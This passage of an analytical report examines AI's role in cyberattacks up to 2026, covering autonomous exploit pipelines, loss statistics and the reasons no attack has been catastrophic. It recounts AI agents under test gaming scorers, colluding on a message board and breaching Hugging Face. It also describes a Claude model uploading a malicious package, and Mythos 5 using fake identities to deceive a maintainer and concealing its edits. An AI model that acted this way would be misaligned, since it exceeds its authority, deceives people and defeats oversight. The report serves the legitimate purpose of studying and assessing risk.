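Two months later Google announced that it had found such a pipeline. The system, called exploit_agent, used several language models to compare web applications before and after a security fix. The changes show what was wrong with the old version, and so how to attack anyone who hasn't installed the new one. The system could then write an exploit and launch it without asking for approval, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, had kept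 an approval step.

It is less clear what exploit_agent achieved. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, Google found it on a server that the attacker had left exposed, and inferred from the server's activity that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attacker had automated everything up to gaining unauthorised access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described it more carefully as a system "set up" to get as far as an attempted break-in. Neither named a victim or gave a number of successful attacks. If the operator pointed the system at French websites, a person was still choosing the targets, at least broadly.

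The FBI provided evidence from outside the AI industry. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that the FBI issued an alert on 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for penetration testing. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology and other sectors. The FBI said ARTEX let people with little technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. The FBI also published indicators of compromise, which Anthropic had not done for GTG-1002.

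Google's researchers noted that such tools "trade stealth for velocity", meaning they work fast but leave traces. Those traces matter less to a criminal who plans to act quickly than to a spy who hopes to stay in a ministry's network for a year.

### What a single company misses

An AI company can see what happens on its own models and little else. Anthropic could not have found LameHug from its own records, because LameHug used Qwen. One espionage group in Google's September 2026 findings switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, so each company could have seen only a fairly innocent-looking part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes two Chinese operations, one for surveillance and one for propaganda, that appeared to have used or tried a second American lab's models as well.

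Attackers can also run a model on computers they control, where no AI provider sees how they use it. According to ITPro, a Chinese-linked group that attacked American medical facilities hosted its own model on cloud systems it had broken into. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform that then ran on local models, so the platform was not affected when Anthropic banned the consultant's account (The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*).

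Attackers can also hide by using stolen access keys, because their requests then appear to come from the customer who owns the key. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. Careful attackers are more likely to hide in these ways, so a provider's records probably overrepresent careless attackers.

Investigators who work for the victims have the opposite difficulty, because a command looks the same on a victim's server whether a person or an agent issued it. Google learned about exploit_agent because its operator had left a server open. If the operator had secured that server, the break-in might have looked like any other.

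### How the same records exaggerate

A provider also sees misuse of AI that has no recorded victims. PROMPTFLUX could not infect a computer, and one Chinese-linked group that used Gemini to design an automated attack framework had only tried to build it when Google disabled its accounts.

Providers can also mistake innocent people for attackers. Several groups got help from Gemini by claiming to be students or players in a hacking competition. Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out that the same questions would be harmless from a real competitor. A company that becomes more suspicious of such questions will catch more attackers but will probably also ban more students. The 832 accounts may include some innocent students, although requiring detailed evidence should have kept their number down.

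Findings can also mislead when other publications repeat them. CyberScoop reported in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the Russian campaign "hit more than 20" organisations, but Anthropic's count included organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. In 2026, Verizon's widely read annual study of data breaches also carried figures from the analysis of banned accounts. Readers may take these for a separate measurement, but they come from 11 months of the same data, supplied by Anthropic.

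## Have AI agents broken into systems without being told to?

In the malicious campaigns known from 2025, people set the goal, no matter how much of the work the AI did. By the end of that year, no laboratory or government seems to have reported an AI agent breaking into a real system on its own initiative outside a test. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act against their developers' intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible".

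The lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing happened. Anthropic first searched its old cybersecurity tests on a large scale in July 2026 and found break-ins from months earlier. The first two victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins. The oldest case it has reported is from January 2026.

During 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's testing institute, AISI, attacked real systems that nobody had asked them to attack. All of them were taking cybersecurity tests, with some of the usual safeguards switched off so that the testers could measure what the models could do. OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, a misconfiguration left Anthropic's models connected, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

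### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve secret text called a "flag". Under the instructions, using any other method would count as a failure.

The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

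An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Within hours they had figured out how to calculate the correct flag for any task.

The agents could have submitted the flags they had obtained and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not using.

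The agents turned to the model-sharing website Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents extracted files from one of the company's servers, ran their own code there and moved through its network. They got into private databases and code collections and shared what they found on the message board. About 700 agents took part. Many stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

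The agents also compromised a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The known harm is mainly unauthorised access to private data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the damage.

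Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since they already had the flags. Early accounts had suggested that they went for the answers to the test. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

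Some agents went further and gave up their own chance of passing. One still had a very large budget for its task when other agents urged it to end its run early for an experiment. It hesitated, then concluded that its prospects were already poor and that the sacrifice was rational. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour, but the investigators did not have permission to investigate this.

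The reviewers had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found no case of it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

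### Real companies in Anthropic's simulated tests

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude broke into three organisations in 6 of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed.

In each run, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt told it that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could search. Three models reached real systems:

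- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get into that company's database.
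- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Anthropic at first blamed the tests more than the models. It wrote that Claude had thought the real systems were part of the simulation, which was arguably a reasonable mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It also disclosed the January case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

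The Mythos 5 run was the main reason the company changed its mind. Early in the run, the model reasoned that uploading the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers it reached showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic's researchers returned to several points in the run, edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and let it continue. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the run, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it had been reckless in pursuing its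 task.

The same method made the research model look worse and Opus 4.7 somewhat better. When the researchers reran the research model, it usually continued its attack, so it may have stopped only by chance. Opus 4.7 had known its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic concluded that these were more serious cases of known faults, not a new kind of fault. It was judging its own product and has an interest in that conclusion. But it also published a correction that made its models look worse, and released the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse.

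### Fake identities in a British test

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's tests. The agents in the test were supposed to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

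In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files containing malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment.

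AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Scientific American reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically instructed to.

AISI's explanation was that the agent kept trying to find a way to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and the evidence was mixed.

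On the day AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation also reported attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Some of the attacks disclosed that day succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Reports since October 2026

On 9 October Anthropic described milder cases, some on American government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls their real-world impact "minimal". In one test, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands and finish its calculations.

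In one case, a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work when the model discovered that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token. The model used a token to query the agency's database without paying the usual fee, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and whether it was a break-in is debatable, since the agency gave out the tokens itself. But it shows that a model can work around a restriction without being asked to hack.

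Outsiders had only begun to check Anthropic's account. METR agreed to investigate the four break-ins, and on 15 October Anthropic said it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Under a much weaker earlier arrangement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) could draw only on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

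### How close the incidents came to the 2023 scenarios

The agents did things that the people running them had not authorised, so these incidents count as loss of control. None of the investigators found a plan to seize power. The incidents differ in other features that matter for the comparison:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's four break-ins | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals beyond the test | None reported, but some agents put the group's research before their own task | None found | None reported |
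| Cooperation between agents | About 1,200 used one message board | None | Later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left |
| Deception | Agents tried to falsify their own records to fool the scorer | No attempt to hide evidence | An agent invented identities to deceive real people |
| Limits in the instructions | Agents could use only the specified vulnerability | None on where to search | No specific ban on using the internet this way or deceiving people |

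The reassuring interpretation is that these tests were badly designed. The testers told capable models to hack, removed safeguards and sometimes set tasks that could not be solved as intended. The agents were trying to pass the tests and showed no sign of seeking power for any other purpose. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating at OpenAI seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once the others found no connection to the test there. Control of those servers would presumably have been useful to a system trying to gain power. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

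If that is right, solvable tasks and clear rules should prevent most of these attacks. The experiments with Opus 4.7 support this, since the model attacked less often when it had reason to think it lacked permission. The strongest evidence against it is that OpenAI's agents put enormous effort into getting around instructions that ruled out other methods.

The alarming reading could be right even if no AI system seeks power for its own sake. Money, access and allies are useful for almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them just to get a better test score. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. OpenAI's agents collected credentials and recruited one another. Bengio and colleagues' 2023 scenario can also begin with an unintended goal like cheating on a test. The agents did not try to take over banks or armies, but an agent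 with a task lasting months would have a reason to keep its access for that long.

The closest match among the 2023 scenarios is a British government scenario for 2030 in which agents seize other people's data and computing power. Its agents come from independent developers late in the decade, while those that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading laboratory in 2026.

The two readings differ most over how much harm an agent would do for the sake of its task. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the question of whether its agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic tested its own models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings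 were simulated. Mythos 5 had made the same statement while attacking real systems.

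## Has AI made cyberattacks more damaging, and has any been catastrophic?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached private data but did little other known harm. Campaigns that people ran deliberately could have done more, and enough of them should have raised the yearly totals of losses and incidents. Several totals rose between 2023 and 2025, but other causes could explain most of the increase, and one important total then fell sharply. No attack reported by December 2026 appears to have caused mass deaths or cost $20 billion, this report's minimum for a catastrophe.

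### Mostly fraud

Victims of online crime reported losses of $12.5 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses rose 67% from 2023 to 2025, but they had grown faster before criminals had much AI to use, by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022.

About 85% of the 2025 losses came from fraud, in which criminals trick people into paying them. The attacks discussed here are closer to what the FBI calls "cyber threats": data breaches, ransomware, other malware, botnets (networks of hijacked machines) and SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. These accounted for $518 million, or 2.5% of the total.

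The FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. It had not done so in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine yet.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649 million | $632 million |
| Fraudulent business emails | $3,047 million | $30 million |
| Tech-support scams | $2,135 million | $19 million |
| Data breaches | $435 million | $4 million |
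| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 |
| Malware | $19 million | $1 million |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million |

Complaints that mention AI account for 4.3% of all losses, and most of that money went to investment scams. Scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once or to imitate a celebrity who recommends a fake investment. These scams do a lot of harm, but they don't require breaking into a computer. Only 144 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints involve the five cyber threats, including 16 about ransomware.

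The count depends on what victims notice. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved, and a company whose files are locked has even less chance of knowing whether a model wrote the ransomware. The count could also be too high in places, since a victim who mentions AI may only suspect that the criminal used it.

The ransomware total also greatly understates the damage. The FBI says the figure usually excludes lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. Some victims report no loss at all, and the total omits cases reported directly to FBI field offices.

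### More ransomware attacks, fewer payments

Ransomware payments worldwide were probably about flat from 2024 to 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had found about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expected the total to reach $900 million as it identified more of the criminals' accounts, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026). Its estimate for 2024 had grown in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million.

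Attacks claimed by ransomware gangs rose by 50% in 2025, while the share of victims who paid fell to 28.8%. That share had been 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If these figures are right, the number of victims who paid fell by about a third in 2025. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 because more gangs went after larger victims.

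AI could have contributed to the extra attacks. Chainalysis warned that AI was helping criminals break into companies and sell the access to other criminals on an industrial scale. The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors criminal markets. If AI made break-ins easier, one would expect a glut of cheap access. But Chainalysis also blamed collections of passwords stolen by malware, and nobody has separated the two effects.

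Chainalysis also gave other explanations for the changes. Police had broken up several large gangs, leaving many small operators, some of whom used malware so badly designed that victims could unlock their files without paying. Companies had become better at recovering from attacks, and regulators had discouraged ransom payments. None of these developments requires AI, and together they could hide an increase in what attackers could do.

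### Britain's rise and fall

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts serious incidents in Britain. It calls incidents nationally significant if they cause sustained disruption to essential services or affect national security, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2025).

The UK recorded 89 "nationally significant" cyber incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, the highest number on record, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). Incidents in a more serious category, "highly significant", rose by almost half to 18, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week*. These counts seemed to be much stronger evidence about AI's effect than the FBI's total, because they exclude ordinary scams.

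NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, 61% fewer than the year before, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Incidents that needed NCSC's help also fell, from 429 to 337, although organisations sent in slightly more reports. These falls make it harder to attribute the earlier rise to AI, because agent-run attacks spread that same year to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, by the company's own account.

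The fall doesn't show that AI made Britain safer either. Incidents tend to come in clusters, because one flaw in a popular product can expose dozens of organisations within days. Staff also have to judge which cases are serious enough to count. The total could change a lot if there were more or fewer of these clusters, or if staff judged cases differently.

NCSC's information about how the attacks began is more useful. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents started in one of four ways: a flaw in an application open to the internet, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a weakness in a remote access service. All four routes existed in 2017, when the Equifax thieves used the first. AI may have made them quicker to find, but it has not replaced them. NCSC had seen AI used in real attacks, but none of that use enabled a new class of attack, according to *AI didn't create the weaknesses,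 it's revealed them* (2026), a summary by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association.

### Days to install a fix

AI's effect should be easiest to see in how soon attackers first use a flaw after it is announced. Models can shorten that time by working out the flaw from its fix, as exploit_agent was set up to do.

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, says the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had "shrunk to days" and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. But the report gives no yearly figures, and a gap of days was not new. In 2017, somebody was scanning Equifax's systems for a vulnerability two days after the public warning about it.

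Such figures can mislead. They cover only flaws that somebody caught attackers exploiting, so better monitoring can shorten the apparent delay before exploitation. Researchers also publish working exploits, which help attackers whether or not they use AI. The damage also depends on how long owners leave the flaw unfixed. Equifax left its flaw unfixed for more than two months, which gave even slow attackers enough time.

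Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches includes figures on attackers' use of AI, but they cover what banned users asked Claude to do and don't measure how much damage followed.

### The costliest attacks

The worst attack of 2024 was probably the one on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments in the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put the cost at about $3 billion. The attackers would hardly have needed AI to get in. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that they had used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity.

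In 2025 a ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage. That is about three times the ransom payments Chainalysis had traced from victims worldwide that year, so payments are a poor measure of harm. Slaughter and May put the cost of the attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer at more than £300 million. North Korea's hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency, 59% of the total stolen that year (Garcia 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*).

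There seems to be no public evidence that AI was important in any of these attacks. The Record, for instance, mentioned AI only in connection with the market for access, not with the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer. This is fairly weak evidence that AI was unimportant, because victims publish little about how attackers got in. But the attacks that AI is known to have carried out, such as GTG-1002's, have no published costs close to those of the attacks above.

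Even the attacks on Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover were far from catastrophic by the $20 billion standard used here. Each cost about an eighth to a sixth of that amount, and less than a third of the usual estimate of NotPetya's cost.

The record for 2026 is less complete because damage estimates often take months. Hackers attacked supermarkets across Europe in the autumn, but The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* gave no figure for the losses. The NCSC's annual review, published in November 2026, still used the attack on Jaguar Land Rover as its example of severe and prolonged disruption, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

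Many smaller crimes can also add up to catastrophic losses without a single catastrophic attack. The FBI's total for 2025 is more than $20 billion, from just over a million complaints averaging about $20,700 each. This is closer to the British government's "AI 'Wild West'" scenario, in which a mass of ordinary crime overwhelms the authorities, than to a blackout or a war. As far as victims could tell, AI still accounted for only a small share of the losses.

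### Were the models good enough?

The simplest explanation for why no attack was catastrophic is that the models were too unreliable. In early 2024, the models AISI tested completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year of experience. By late 2025 they completed half, and one model had become the first to complete a task that usually requires more than ten years' experience. Claude was still making up results in GTG-1002's campaign in 2025.

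This explanation fits 2024 well and 2025 fairly well, but it fits 2026 much less well, when Claude Mythos Preview could complete whole simulated intrusions alone. Unreliability also matters less for some attacks than for others. A self-spreading program like NotPetya doesn't need a model after its release, so AI only has to help write it, and the author can try again after failed drafts.

Restricted access to the best models could partly explain why there was no catastrophic AI-driven cyberattack in 2026, since none of the attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 cases used Mythos. But there was no catastrophe in 2024 or 2025 either, when anyone could pay to use most of the leading models.

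A restriction also helps only for a limited time. AISI's 2025 report put open models, which anyone can download and run, four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the same gap applied to hacking, open models would have matched the Mythos Preview of April 2026 between August and December. This is a rough estimate at best, because the gap is an average over general abilities and may be wider for cyberattacks. NCSC was nevertheless worried enough by December to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

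### What attackers lacked

Perhaps a lack of skill never held most attackers back. Anyone can buy access to a company for a few hundred dollars, and the four common ways in are old and well understood. Richard Horne, NCSC's chief executive, blamed organisations that had done "tech on the cheap" for decades. If criminals already have more ways into companies than they can use, a tool that finds more adds little. The ransomware figures fit this explanation. Gangs claimed many more victims in 2025 but earned about the same, because fewer victims paid.

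This explanation fits ordinary crime well but catastrophe much less well, because far fewer people know how to damage a power grid or a chemical plant for weeks than know how to lock a company's files. Hendrycks and colleagues thought in 2023 that perhaps only states had the skills to attack infrastructure. By giving those skills to more people, AI could greatly increase the risk of the worst attacks even if it had little effect on crime totals. Mythos Preview's success against simulated industrial control systems is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

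The attackers' motives are a better explanation because they apply in every year, however good the models were. A ransomware gang wants its victim to stay in business and pay. North Korea steals cryptocurrency for money and would gain nothing by destroying the markets where it spends that money. States that could do serious damage have to consider how the victim would respond. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations supporting it in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% had links to states. None of the incidents is known to have caused anything like a catastrophe, though the states involved evidently had the interest and ability to attack.

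NotPetya is the main reason not to rely on attackers' motives to limit the damage. Its victims included companies around the world with no obvious part in Russia's conflict with Ukraine, so an attack can do far more damage than the attacker's aims suggest. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost about $2.5 billion, far more than the criminals can have hoped to get in ransom. Motives can also change suddenly if a war starts, and a state that has spent years getting into its rival's infrastructure will then have the access it needs. Horne said in November 2026 that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and was best placed to do so.

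### Safeguards and defences

AI companies stopped some attacks by banning the attackers, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Safeguards also improved. AISI found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of another model released six months earlier.

But AISI could still get past the safeguards, and attackers have ways to evade bans. A ban after two weeks can interrupt an espionage campaign, but it would come too late to stop a program that spreads by itself and can do its damage within hours. Safeguards therefore probably prevented some harm from clumsy or cautious attackers, but they were probably not much of a barrier to a capable state that wanted a disaster.

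Defenders also used AI, including to repair SQLite and curl. In Britain, a pilot of the NCSC's Project DROMOS used leading models to search government code and found hundreds of potential issues. Some may be false alarms or trivial, as some were at curl.

It is hard to show that such work prevented a catastrophe, because a repaired flaw leaves no trace of the attack that might have used it. Some of the improvement in defence had little to do with AI. NCSC warned 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises through its Early Warning service in the year to August 2026, and good backups make a ransom demand easier to refuse. Much of the newest spending came too late to affect the past three years. In October 2026 the British government announced £60 million for the first phase of a national system of automated defence, and it has committed £40 million to a unit that will respond to uncontrolled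 AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

### Too early to say?

Attackers may need more time. Criminals have to learn new tools, and a spy may stay hidden in a network for years before doing any damage. By the end of 2026, agents that could run most of an attack had been available to criminals for only a year or two, and models that could complete one alone in tests had existed for only months.

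The explanation that it is too early fits any quiet period, however long, so it is useful only with a date attached. In November 2026, NCSC wrote that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware on Britain's critical infrastructure was "highly likely" (80–90%) by 2028. If no such attack has happened by then, "too early" will be a much weaker explanation. An attack that fits the forecast may still be minor, since even a program as simple as LameHug would arguably count as AI-powered malware.

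The most convincing explanation for the whole period is therefore that attackers had no reason to cause mass destruction, and unreliable models were a strong additional reason before 2026. This is not very reassuring, because models have already become more reliable, and the other protection depends on decisions by a small number of governments and on nobody releasing something they can't control.

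### Attack against defence

In its assessment to 2027, the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely (25–35%) by that year and expected skilled people to remain involved. But it judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and so increase the frequency and intensity of attacks, mainly by improving existing methods. It expected the most important change to come from AI that helps people find flaws and write exploits for them.

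NCSC and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. NCSC thought it almost certain that a "digital divide" would open between organisations that kept up and a large number that did not, and saw a remote chance (0–5%) that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. If defences failed to improve in time, it saw a realistic possibility (40–50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers.

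Both may be right to avoid a single answer, because the balance between attackers and defenders differs from one organisation to another. A bank with a large security team can search its code with the latest model, fix what it finds and watch its network with other AI tools. A small water company may depend on equipment that nobody has updated for twenty years and that can't run modern security software. The same model then helps the bank's defenders and the water company's attackers. The risk of a catastrophe depends less on the average balance than on how many essential services are in the water company's position.

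Defenders could gain an advantage over time, because each fix to a shared program protects everyone who installs it, and an exploit becomes less useful as more people do. A well-maintained project such as curl might eventually run out of serious flaws that AI can find. But developers keep writing new code, often with AI, and finding flaws is quicker than getting every owner to install the fix. According to techUK's summary, NCSC concluded in its 2026 review that finding and patching flaws by hand could not keep pace with machines. It wanted software makers to prevent whole classes of flaw from the start.

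AI systems are also new targets for attackers. Companies are connecting these systems to their data and machinery, and an attacker may be able to take one over through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads. In 2025, the NCSC already considered that this could give attackers a way into other systems. An AI tool that a company installs to protect its network may therefore also add a weakness.

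### What three quiet years can prove

If catastrophes were always going to be rare, three years without one is weak evidence that the warnings were exaggerated.

Suppose that without AI the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 2% a year. A sceptic thinks AI has not changed this, while a pessimist thinks AI has raised it to 10%. The chance of three years without such an attack is 94% (0.98³) if the sceptic is right and 73% (0.9³) if the pessimist is right, so both would have expected to see none.

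The quiet years had a 94% chance of happening if the sceptic is right and a 73% chance if the pessimist is right, so they favour the sceptic by only about 1.3 to 1. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give the pessimist a 44% chance. It would take about 35 quiet years for the evidence to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1. Yet the two views differ greatly, since the sceptic expects an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years and the pessimist expects a 65% chance.

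The evidence is weaker still if AI raised the risk only when models like Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. In that case, the earlier years provide no evidence about the new level of risk, and eight months without a catastrophic attack favour the sceptic's view by less than 1.1 to 1.

Years without a catastrophe are evidence against extreme forecasts. A forecast of a 90% chance of catastrophe every year, for example, would imply a one-in-a-thousand chance of three years without one. But none of the main warnings of 2023 were nearly that extreme.

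Averages from ordinary years are also misleading, because a few attacks cause much of the damage. Anyone who judged the danger in early 2017 by the previous year's losses would have had little warning of NotPetya. Near misses, such as Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, are more common than disasters, so they can show a change in the danger sooner. The number of systems a new flaw exposes before owners repair it might also help. After a group of flaws called PHP2Shell was discovered, NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts. If investigators regularly published such cases and how close each came to serious harm, people could see the risk rising before a catastrophe happened.
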